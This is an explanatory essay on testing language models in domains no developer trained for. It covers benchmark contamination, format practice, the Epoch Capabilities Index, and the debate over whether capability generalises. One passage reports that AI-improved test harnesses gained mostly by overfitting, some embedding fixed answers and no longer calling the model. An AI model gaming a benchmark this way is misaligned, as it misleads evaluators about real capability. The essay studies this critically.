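# Testing AI models in domains nobody optimized for as a measure of general capability

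## What a neglected domain is and why models are tested there

A neglected domain is a field of tasks for which, as far as outsiders can tell, no AI developer has deliberately trained its models. An obscure board game or a rarely used programming language can be one. Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and many of the best-known benchmarks cover coding and mathematics, the subjects on which developers train hardest. A high score on these may reflect either preparation for that kind of test or general capability, meaning whatever ability, if any, makes a model better at many unrelated tasks. Researchers test language models in neglected domains because a domain that nobody prepared for should separate the two, though whether it does depends partly on how models acquire their skills.

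### Pretraining, post-training and reasoning RL

In pretraining, a developer trains an untrained neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text from the web and elsewhere. The result is a base model, whose knowledge covers whatever was in the text, from chess commentary to old exam papers and the rulebooks of minor games. Nobody reads most of this text before training, so a company can sell a model that has learned the rules of a game no one at the company has heard of.

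Post-training uses material chosen by people to turn the base model into one that follows instructions. For Olmo 3, a model with public training data, post-training used worked answers, then comparisons between better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. Post-training is the natural stage for targeting, which is deliberate work by a developer or competitor to raise scores in a particular domain or on a particular test.

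Reasoning RL is the part of post-training that rewards a model for answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the kind of reasoning used in successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can compare a number with the correct answer or run a test. Games suit it too because the rules determine who won, and any published game could become training material if a developer had a reason to use it. Transfer is improvement in one domain caused by training in another.

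### Four ways to a higher score

The simplest way for a score to rise without any gain in generality is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for this by showing base models a few solved problems and a test question, then letting them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, with the official solutions. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Marking every reproduced item wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of the items anyway, but its reproduction of the test is hard to explain without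 contamination.

Contamination can enter in post-training too. When asked to list its instructions for a task in musical harmony, another Chinese model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. Contamination can also be accidental. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that Olmo's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Olmo's makers reported scores. Olmo's makers have since fixed the error.

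A model can also get better at the form of a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They had no significant lead on two other tests, which scored a model by the probability it assigned to each answer. Rewriting those same questions as multiple choice produced a lead, which memory of the questions could hardly explain because their content had not changed. When every model received the same training on relevant tasks, the gaps on MMLU and GSM8K shrank to about half a point. These models are old now, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age.

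Practice on lookalike tasks gives a model more than familiarity with a format. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) suggests that after three school-maths questions a model may still have to reason its way through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may need only something like "muscle memory" for the next. Spiesberger and colleagues measured an effect of this sort by training Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the untouched half. It stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles, but this is a weak control because Olmo scored near chance on them. Even at 4 lookalikes per 10,000 training examples, the researchers' estimate of the natural rate, scores on untouched MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points. Developers' filters offer little protection, as no single standard method removed more than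 6.5% of the lookalikes the team found in Olmo's data.

A score can also rise without any change to the model. Every test runs through a harness, the software that gives the model its task, keeps its memory and passes on its actions. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined harnesses that an AI system had improved automatically and attributed 89% of the gain, on average, to overfitting to the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the new harness contained fixed solutions and no longer called the model. The Decoder reported a similar pattern for a hand-built harness on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game environments invented for testing. Using that harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a known environment and 0% in an unfamiliar one.

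Contamination ("benchleaking" in current slang) is easily confused with targeting ("benchmaxxing"). A developer that generates a million practice problems in the style of a benchmark, without using the benchmark itself, is targeting it without contamination, while a careless web crawl can cause contamination by picking up a benchmark nobody meant to target. Usage varies; *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), for instance, defines contamination to include any training data from the same distribution as the test. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) draw a more practical boundary, based on whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure.

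A newly written, unpublished test keeps a model from answering from memory, but the model may still benefit from a familiar format if the new questions are also multiple choice. It may also benefit from having trained on similar questions. Scores on MuSR rose after fine-tuning even on the half of the items that the fine-tuning had left out. Angulo and colleagues call this "new item, old template". For harnesses, the evidence is mixed. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) exposed overfitting by testing a tuned harness on unseen tasks, where the average success rate stayed at 63.2%. But *Harness-Delta Attribution* found a benchmark whose practice and test portions shared a quirk of construction, so a harness that exploited the quirk did well on both.

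### Novelty for the system and for its developer

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguished situations that are new to a system from those that are also new to its developer. In nearly every game, a chess program handles positions that nobody has played before. But its programmers knew it would play chess, and much of the skill it shows is theirs. Chollet called the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before "developer-aware generalization".

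Chollet's definition of intelligence follows the same line. He identified it with efficiency in acquiring skills, over some range of tasks, given what the system starts with (its priors), how much practice it gets (its experience) and how far the task departs from that practice (its generalisation difficulty). Leaving out the weights for the value of each task and the probabilities of different courses of practice, each task on which the system reaches a set level of skill contributes

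generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages these contributions. Suppose two systems with equal priors reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10 million. Their final scores match, yet by Chollet's measure the first is far more intelligent. This is why he objected to comparing systems by skill alone: with unlimited data, a developer can "buy" as much skill as it likes.

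A test in a neglected domain is meant to measure how well a model handles tasks that are new to its developer, but it does so only roughly. Pretraining may have covered the domain unintentionally, and outsiders cannot quantify a model's priors or experience when the training data are secret. A single score also measures a model's skill but not how fast it learns.

### Five kinds of domain

Candidate domains differ a good deal in how many of the four problems they remove.

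| Kind of domain | Seen items | Practised format | Lookalike tasks | Tuned harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items in a familiar game | Removes | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Obscure published game | Mostly removes | Partly removes | Partly removes | Removes until the test draws attention |
| Undisclosed game | Removes | Leaves | Partly removes | Mostly removes |
| Formal language with little training data | Partly removes | Leaves | Partly removes | Leaves |
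| Environment invented for the test | Removes | Partly removes | Mostly removes until release | Removes until release |

*Chess Puzzles* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on new puzzles from a familiar game. A program starts each game with six random moves a side, then lets the chess engine Stockfish continue at a randomly drawn strength. The full-strength engine then searches for positions where the player missed the one best move, and a filter removes those where that move is an obvious capture. The resulting 100 positions appear in no other source. Chess problems are widely available, though, and a developer could generate millions more by the same method.

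Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models repeatedly play an obscure published card-based board game. Repeated play comes closer than a one-off score to measuring learning, which is what interests Chollet. The rules are public and other card games resemble it, so models have probably had some exposure. Such a game stays neglected mainly because nobody has a reason to train on it, and a popular benchmark would give developers a reason.

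Secrecy offers firmer protection. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) uses a variant of a well-known game and withholds its name, the prompt and the positions. It is hard to train for a game, or build a harness around it, without knowing which game it is. Training data could still include similar tasks by accident, because the parent game is famous and models must pick one best move from a text description, as in the chess puzzles. The secrecy is also incomplete, because anyone who tests a model through its provider's interface sends the provider the questions. The questions are therefore only semi-private, even though they are unpublished.

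Rare formal languages change the notation but keep much of the task. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) discusses MirrorCode, which has models rebuild large software packages from scratch, in some cases in languages with little training data. EsoLang-Bench goes further and uses esoteric languages. A model has few programs in the language to imitate, but it has had a lot of practice at programming, and if the problem is a standard one, it may know the algorithm from Python. In that case, a good score shows that the model can apply its skill in an unfamiliar notation, which is a narrower finding than showing that it can solve an unfamiliar problem.

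Researchers create the fifth kind specifically for testing. For gg-bench, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, had OpenAI's o1 model write 1,000 two-player games, each with a rulebook and working code. They trained game-playing programs as opponents and discarded games that crashed, never ended or failed other checks. They also required one version of the opponent to beat another more than 80% of the time, which showed that the weaker version, the one language models would face, could be beaten. Only 126 games remained. If those leak, researchers can generate more. The games may not be very new, though, because a language model composed them from patterns in its training text. One of the remaining games, for example, is a duel of spells based on rock-paper-scissors.

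### Reading a gap between two scores

Suppose a model scores 80% in a game that its developer used for reasoning RL and 40% in a game that, as far as anyone knows, no developer has touched. At least three explanations, separately or together, could account for the gap, so the scores alone don't show that half of the model's apparent ability came from preparation.

If a model scores 80% in a game it was trained on and 40% in an unknown one, one explanation is that the training did not transfer. Researchers can check this by running the version of the model from just before the game training. If that version scored 30% in the trained game and 38% in the unknown one, training added 50 points in the first and only 2 in the second, so almost nothing transferred. If it scored 30% and 15%, training added 50 points and 25, so a large amount transferred even though the final gap is the same 40 points.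 Outsiders rarely have the earlier version. They usually compare successive releases instead, which is a poorer test because a new release differs from the old one in many ways.

If a model scores 80% on a familiar game and 40% on an unknown one, the unknown game may simply be harder. If people with similar practice at both games also score 80% and 40%, difficulty could account for the whole gap. But a small test gives an unreliable human baseline. When Epoch AI gave five chess players 20 puzzles each, their scores ranged from 40% to 75%, and a player rated 2035 scored 75% while one rated 2265 scored 50%. On 20 puzzles, luck alone can move a score by about 20 points in either direction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisers tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3 without selecting for puzzle-solving experience. That group is a better match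 for a game nobody has practised than a panel of chess experts would be.

Another problem is poor elicitation. Elicitation is the effort made to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, memory and compute. When it is poor, the problem is often visible in transcripts. Outside auditors of the chess puzzles noticed that several versions of Claude frequently used up their token budget, the cap on how much text they could produce, without submitting a move. Epoch AI changed the harness so that a model in that position has to answer. In Earthborne Rangers, one setting limits how much text can accumulate before the software condenses it. Lowering that limit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and reduced Claude Fable 5's by 11.9, so no single value was fair to both. Few readers could spot such effects from published results, since Angulo and colleagues found elicitation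 budgets in only 13% of the documents they audited.

If the invented model went from 40% to 70% with a larger budget and a place to keep notes, most of the gap came from the setup, not from a failure to transfer. But researchers who keep adjusting the setup until the model does well at the unknown game are fitting the setup to the test. It is safer to choose the budget, memory and prompt using other games, then run both the trained game and the unknown one without further changes.

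## Two explanations of why test scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 when models rank in the same order on two benchmarks and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other), and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A later passage on Epoch's page swaps the last two figures, apparently by mistake.

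This agreement arises partly because newer models usually beat older ones at everything, so any two tests that span several years of releases will rank the models in much the same order. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged three to sixteen because both increase with age, but they correlate much less among ten-year-olds. Some benchmarks in Epoch AI's data cover models from 2019 to 2025 and others only those released since December 2024, and Epoch AI warns that tests covering a shorter period may disagree more. Some pairs of benchmarks also have very few models in common, with a minimum of five.

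Newer models are better at everything. This may be because developers raised some general ability, or because they worked on each subject separately and released the results together. A neglected domain should improve in the first case and stay behind in the second.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because a benchmark is informative only for a short time. Weak models all score near 0% on it and strong ones near 100%, so comparing models released years apart requires linking easy benchmarks to hard ones. The method places models and benchmarks on the same scale, much as chess players and puzzles are rated on the same scale.

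The index assumes that a model's score depends on three quantities:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI reports as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α_b is the slope, which determines how fast the expected score rises with capability. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% as capability rises further. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, with a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

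A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. For the original version, Ho and colleagues minimised the squared errors on 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Models A and B can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as model C took one with each of them. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now covers 41 benchmarks and uses a Bayesian fitting method, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability.

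The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling both and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and placed everything else relative to them. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that Anthropic has adopted the method and, since Claude Mythos Preview, has published its own version, which adds results from internal benchmarks.

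The formula assumes a single ability, so it would assign every model an ECI even if skill at maths were unrelated to skill at coding. The existence of an ECI is therefore not evidence of general capability. A close match between the actual scores and those predicted from the fitted numbers is better evidence. The predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

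Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a picture was taken, while Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. They also say that a single number oversimplifies what models can do.

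### What principal component analysis finds

Principal component analysis doesn't require choosing the number of abilities in advance. Given a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, it finds the set of weights, one per benchmark, that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. That set of weights is the first component. Each later component captures as much as possible of the remaining differences while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If every test ranked the models alike, the first component would capture nearly all the variance, a measure of how much the scores differ. With unrelated tests, many components would share the variance about equally.

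Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the ECI as of late 2025. It includes only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, uses each model's best result across its reasoning settings, and fills in missing scores with averages from similar models. The first component captures about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so a model gets a high total by doing well on all the benchmarks. For example, the weight is 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.29 for Aider polyglot (programming), 0.28 for a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier, and 0.27 for Balrog (a collection of games).

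Any table of numbers, even random ones, yields further components, so Epoch AI ran the same analysis on random data of the same shape and compared the components' sizes. The second component was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise would produce. The second component gives positive weight to simulated office work, operating a computer and building factories in the game Factorio. It gives negative weight to understanding video, predicting where a falling ball will land and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest totals on it were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is how the component got the name "Claudiness".

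Half the variance is a lot for a single component to explain, but the analysis can't separate measurement error from skill specific to one subject in the other half. Filling in missing scores from similar models may also make the tests look more consistent than they are. The first component depends, too, on which benchmarks are included. If the table had fifteen coding tests and one board game, that component would mostly measure coding.

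The general pattern was already known by then. Researchers in educational testing had long used item response theory, the source of the ECI's formula, to compare pupils who sat different exams, and Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo had applied it to AI benchmarks by 2020. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reduced language models' results to a few principal components. According to Ho and colleagues, those components rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute within some families of models.

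### The deep view

Epoch AI calls one explanation of why scores rise together "deep". In its pure form, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer can improve a model only by raising that ability. Scores then improve everywhere, including in games that nobody at the company has heard of. An obscure game may be hard for every model, which the ECI treats as high difficulty, but on the deep view, scores in it should still rise with the index.

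The early history of language models fits this explanation. Researchers used to build a specialised system for each language task, such as translation or answering questions. Then models that had only been pretrained outperformed many of those systems.

Models trained with the same recipe allow a cleaner comparison. Ho and colleagues looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA, with four models in each, and treated the data and algorithms within a generation as the same. In all three, capability rose with training compute. A developer that adds only compute has bought no new data, so buying data subject by subject can't explain this gain or the rise in Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's components. But the training text already covered most of the subjects on the tests, and a larger network with more training learns more from the same text. So the result shows that compute improves performance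 on subjects the data cover, which is a weaker finding than improvement on subjects the data lack.

The link with METR's time horizon is probably the most striking result in the deep view's favour. METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems, mostly on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. The time horizon wasn't among the 38 benchmarks behind the original index. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and used the rest for validation. The R² was 0.85, meaning that the line accounted for 85% of the variation. Eighteen of the individual benchmarks had enough data for the same exercise, and their median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified, also a software test, had a negative R², meaning that its predictions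 were worse than guessing the average every time.

A broad index thus predicted performance on software tasks better than a software benchmark did, which we would expect if a shared ability mattered more than the subject. Six individual benchmarks predicted performance better than the index, but each had data for at most 13 models, so the ranking of the predictors could easily change. Both the index and performance on the software tasks again rise with release date.

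When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 represent four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase. By August 2026, Epoch AI was saying that the correlation had held before METR's measure saturated. Even while it held, the correlation linked the index to performance on software tasks, which developers train on as heavily as any others, so it could not show what happens in a neglected domain.

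Some supporters of the deep view have more recently claimed that reasoning RL has crossed a threshold. The precedent is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could attempt many new tasks from an instruction or a few examples. Reinforcement learning may have reached a similar point once developers applied it to enough kinds of task, so models are now "getting better at everything all at once". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Barber and Denain quote, says that models trained on varied checkable tasks "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". Breaking a problem into parts, testing a guess and abandoning a failed approach are useful in both a spreadsheet and a card game, so a model that learned these strategies on one task could use them on the other.

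Epoch AI considers it "entirely possible" that models have crossed such a threshold, citing their improvement in an undisclosed game and their good results in rare programming languages. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, expressed a similar view in an interview, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Because reinforcement learning already generalises in practice, he thought it unlikely that AI would become extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark or an environment but never really generalise.

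### The contingent view and what developers pay for

The "contingent" view is that models have many separate abilities and developers must work on each one separately. Customers want a model that can write code, read contracts and fill in spreadsheets, so developers train each release for all three, and the scores rise together. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. A modern model may differ mainly in how many subjects it has trained on. The writer Steve Newman has asked how far a developer could get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning into the range of tasks the model has practised. If the contingent view is right, AI progress can go only as far as this approach can take it.

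Claudiness is a small piece of evidence for this. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model works through a long programming job by itself, and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced maths. If one ability governed both, improving the coding should have improved the maths too. But a large shared ability with a little specialisation would also produce one large component and one small one, so the deep view can fit the result with a small amendment.

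The RL environments that developers buy are better evidence of what they optimize for. An RL environment is a simulated setting in which a model can act, such as a code repository or a copy of a travel website, with tasks and usually an automatic grader. Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers about the market for them. Several put the price of one task at roughly $200 to $2,000, with $20,000 possible but rare. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Maths and code came first, and the main growth now is in office work such as expense reports and customer databases. One founder explained that developers look for "what's valuable and what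 is quantifiable". That gives them little reason to buy an environment for an obscure board game, which is easy to score but has little commercial value.

The totals are less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic, probably the largest buyer, was spending tens of millions a year, and expected such spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If Anthropic was spending $50 million, a fivefold increase would bring the total to $250 million, a quarter of $1 billion. The $1 billion figure comes from a leaked plan, and nothing on record shows that Anthropic spent that much.

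Developers also pay for human expertise in specific professions. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering attorneys that rate. Mercor, which supplies such experts, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, report that about 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. That revenue covers many kinds of training data, so it shouldn't be added to the figures for environments. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, also about Mercor, credits firms of this kind with helping developers reach high performance in new domains. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes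 estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Forbes got the number from two entrepreneurs, who heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, so it is a rough guide at best.

EconoTimes also relays a result from Mercor, which sells training tasks. Specialists working for Mercor prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an Alibaba model. Its success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks went from 16.1% to 27.3%. It isn't known whether anyone bought the training tasks, but at the prices Barber and Denain heard, they would cost between about $390,000 and $3.9 million, or roughly $35,000 to $345,000 per percentage point gained, excluding compute. The relayed figures don't cover unrelated subjects. If the model also improved at chess, for example, each point would cost less than this estimate.

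Heavy spending on many subjects doesn't rule out broad transfer. If the deep view is right and practice on varied tasks produces a general skill, a developer would still buy environments in many subjects. Supporters of the deep view can also point out that environments are a small part of what developers spend. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026, and an estimate by Mechanize that training on a single task uses about $2,400 of compute, more than most tasks cost to buy.

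Some interviewees talked as though transfer were real but uneven. One founder said that maths tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. A researcher wanted tasks that resemble each other and draw on common skills. Neither consideration would matter to a buyer if getting better at one subject didn't help with any other.

### Transfer that fades with distance

An intermediate view is that training helps related domains a lot and remote ones little. Epoch AI leans towards this view. It describes models' reasoning as already quite flexible, but says that how well it generalises is less clear farther from the training data, especially on tasks that are hard to check.

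All three views are claims about the transfer rate, which is the number of points a model gains in one domain when training in another raises its score there by one point. For example, suppose a developer trains a model on coding, maths and office work, with enough practice in each to raise that domain's score by 10 points on its own, but does not train it on an obscure card game. This example ignores the 100% ceiling on scores.

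- With a transfer rate of 1 everywhere, as in the pure deep view, all three trained subjects gain 30 points and so does the card game.
- With a rate of 0, as in the pure contingent view, the trained subjects gain 10 points each and the card game gains nothing.
- With a rate of 0.5 among the trained subjects and 0.2 from each of them to the card game, the trained subjects gain 20 points and the card game gains 6.

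In every case, scores in the three trained subjects rise by the same amount. Developers don't publish how much practice they gave, so someone who sees only those scores can't tell whether a 30-point gain came from perfect transfer or from three times as much practice with no transfer. Of the four scores, only the one for the card game can be used to tell the possibilities apart.

The intermediate view is the easiest of the three to believe but the hardest to refute, because researchers have no agreed measure of the distance between two domains. A rare programming language, for example, may resemble Python in its algorithms but not in its notation. If researchers call a domain distant only after models do badly there, any result fits the view. To test it, they would have to rank domains by distance beforehand, using features such as notation, rules, task length and ease of checking, and then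 see whether gains shrink as distance increases.

### Predictions for a neglected domain

The views differ on what happens to scores both before and after publicity draws developers to a domain.

| View | While the domain is neglected | After developers begin to train on it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Scores climb in step with the index, and models rank much as they do elsewhere | Little change from the existing trend |
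| Contingent | Scores stay nearly flat while trained domains improve | A sharp rise for developers that train on it, and none in similar domains they leave alone |
| Intermediate | Scores climb, but more slowly the farther the domain is from what developers train on | A small rise if the domain was close to earlier training, a large one if it was distant, and some gain in its near relatives |

A modest jump in scores after publicity wouldn't refute the deep view, because contamination or practice with a test's format can raise scores once developers take an interest. A slow climb before the publicity wouldn't refute the contingent view, because pretraining may have covered the game. The size of the gains matters more than their presence. If scores in trained domains rise 30 points, a 25-point rise on a neglected game favours the deep view, while a 3-point rise favours the contingent view.

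The gap between rich and poor developers can also help distinguish the two explanations. If developers buy each ability separately, a large data budget doesn't help in a game that nobody pays to train for, so the leaders' advantage should shrink there. If the leaders have more general capability, their advantage should be about as wide as on the index. It could even be wider, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far they trail the leaders.

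Ordinary benchmark tables can't test these predictions because nearly all the domains they cover are ones that someone had a reason to train on. For the ECI, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. These criteria are sensible for an index, but economic value and wide use also give developers a reason to target a domain, and all three views predict improvement in such domains. Adding ten more benchmarks of the same sort would make the ECI more precise but wouldn't help settle the dispute.

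In 2025, Epoch AI proposed finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. It named two obstacles. Outsiders can't be sure what counts as unusual because the training data is secret. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract the most attention, so the neglected domains people have heard of are likely to be the ones where models lag. A collection of famous failures would therefore make the contingent view look right even if most neglected domains were improving in line with the general dimension. Researchers can avoid this second bias by choosing domains before they see any model's score and publishing all the results, including the unremarkable ones.

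## The case that neglected domains cannot measure generality

A sceptic can deny that results from an obscure game measure generality, even if the domain was chosen before anyone saw a score, for four reasons. Nobody outside a developer can confirm that a domain is neglected. The neglected domains people have heard of tend to be ones where models failed. No finite set of tasks represents all tasks. And a domain nobody trains on may have no use. Answering one of these arguments does not answer the others.

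### Outsiders cannot confirm neglect

This argument has two premises: a score is evidence of generality only if the developer did not train for the domain, and outsiders cannot see what a developer trained on. If both are true, outsiders never know whether a given score is evidence of generality.

The second premise is largely true. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, although the index had also changed its criteria and added companies. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

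Open training data would help identify neglected tests, but only provisionally. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for items that would teach a model to solve a test problem, even if the wording was different. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of the problems in a test drawn from CodeForces, a competitive-programming site. They found none for MuSR, which suggests that it is neglected, but they did not search the other 99% of the pretraining data. The AI judge that compared problems also missed 30% of the matches in which one CodeForces problem was a special case of another.

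Without the data, outsiders must rely on indirect signs, such as which tests developers advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the 2025 launch announcements of 11 developers. It found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases, though 27 of the releases mentioned none. The most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular in 16%. The paper classed ten of the top 15 as at least partly mathematical and three as coding, and none of the 15 was a game.

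The less popular benchmarks matter more here. Most benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. A domain that ten developers ignore may be one that the eleventh has worked on, so testers have to check each developer separately. To find the benchmarks that developers rely on most as evidence of capability, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) kept only those cited in at least two of five recent release reports. Applied to the 2025 announcements, that rule would discard the 89 benchmarks that appeared in only one release. A search for neglected domains needs the opposite rule, which excludes a domain after a single mention.

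They should also repeat the check, because about 28% of the benchmarks in the 2025 announcements were released that same year, including all 12 that tested strategic planning.

It makes sense to exclude a domain that developers mention, but the lack of a mention is only a weak reason to include one. Developers choose which of their internal results to advertise, and Baack and colleagues left out model cards, the technical documents that accompany many releases. The strength of the evidence depends on what percentage of the developers who trained on a domain would mention it, which outsiders don't know. Suppose that 10% of developers have trained on a certain kind of puzzle. If 60% of those would mention it at launch, the chance that a developer who doesn't mention it has trained on it is about 4%. If only 20% would mention it, the chance is about 8%, barely lower than the original 10%.

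The impossibility of confirming that a domain was neglected casts doubt mainly on good results, because hidden training nearly always raises scores. If a developer secretly trained a model on an obscure game and the model still plays badly, the result is even stronger evidence against its generality than it first seemed.

### Famous failures are a biased sample

Epoch AI suspects that people hear mostly about the tests that top models fail. If so, an average over the well-known neglected domains will understate how well these models do across neglected domains as a whole.

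The selection can begin before anyone publishes a test. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, began with about 30 proposals from its creators' colleagues and ended up with eight or nine tasks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) notes that one ground for rejecting a proposal was "insufficient headroom", meaning that existing systems already did too well. The rule makes sense for a benchmark meant to last, but it leaves only tasks that make the systems of the day look weak.

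The distortion can be large. A new generation of models might gain 20 points on 80 obscure games and 2 points on another 20, for a true average gain of 16.4 points. If researchers write about a tenth of the games where models improved a lot and half of those where they barely improved, the literature will cover 8 games from the first group and 10 from the second. The average gain across the published cases will be 10 points, and most of those cases will be failures.

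Selection can also exaggerate progress. If researchers build a test from items that today's best model got wrong, that model scores near zero partly because of its particular weaknesses. Next year's model will have somewhat different weaknesses and will do better on those items even if it is no more capable overall. Scores on such a test therefore start too low and tend to rise too fast, which can mislead both people who doubt that models generalise and people who believe they do.

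Choosing domains in advance and publishing every result avoids both distortions. A game on which every model scores 98% can't show improvement, but researchers can choose the game blind and then make it harder by a fixed rule, such as using a larger board or a stronger opponent. Later gains will still be informative, although the scores will depend on the difficulty they chose. This approach works better for future tests than for existing ones, because readers of a published failure usually can't tell how many less interesting domains the researchers tried first.

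### No finite set of tasks stands for all tasks

The next argument would apply even if developers published all their data and researchers chose every domain at random from a list. Raji and colleagues take their title from a 1974 *Sesame Street* picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world, with rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall. At the end he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

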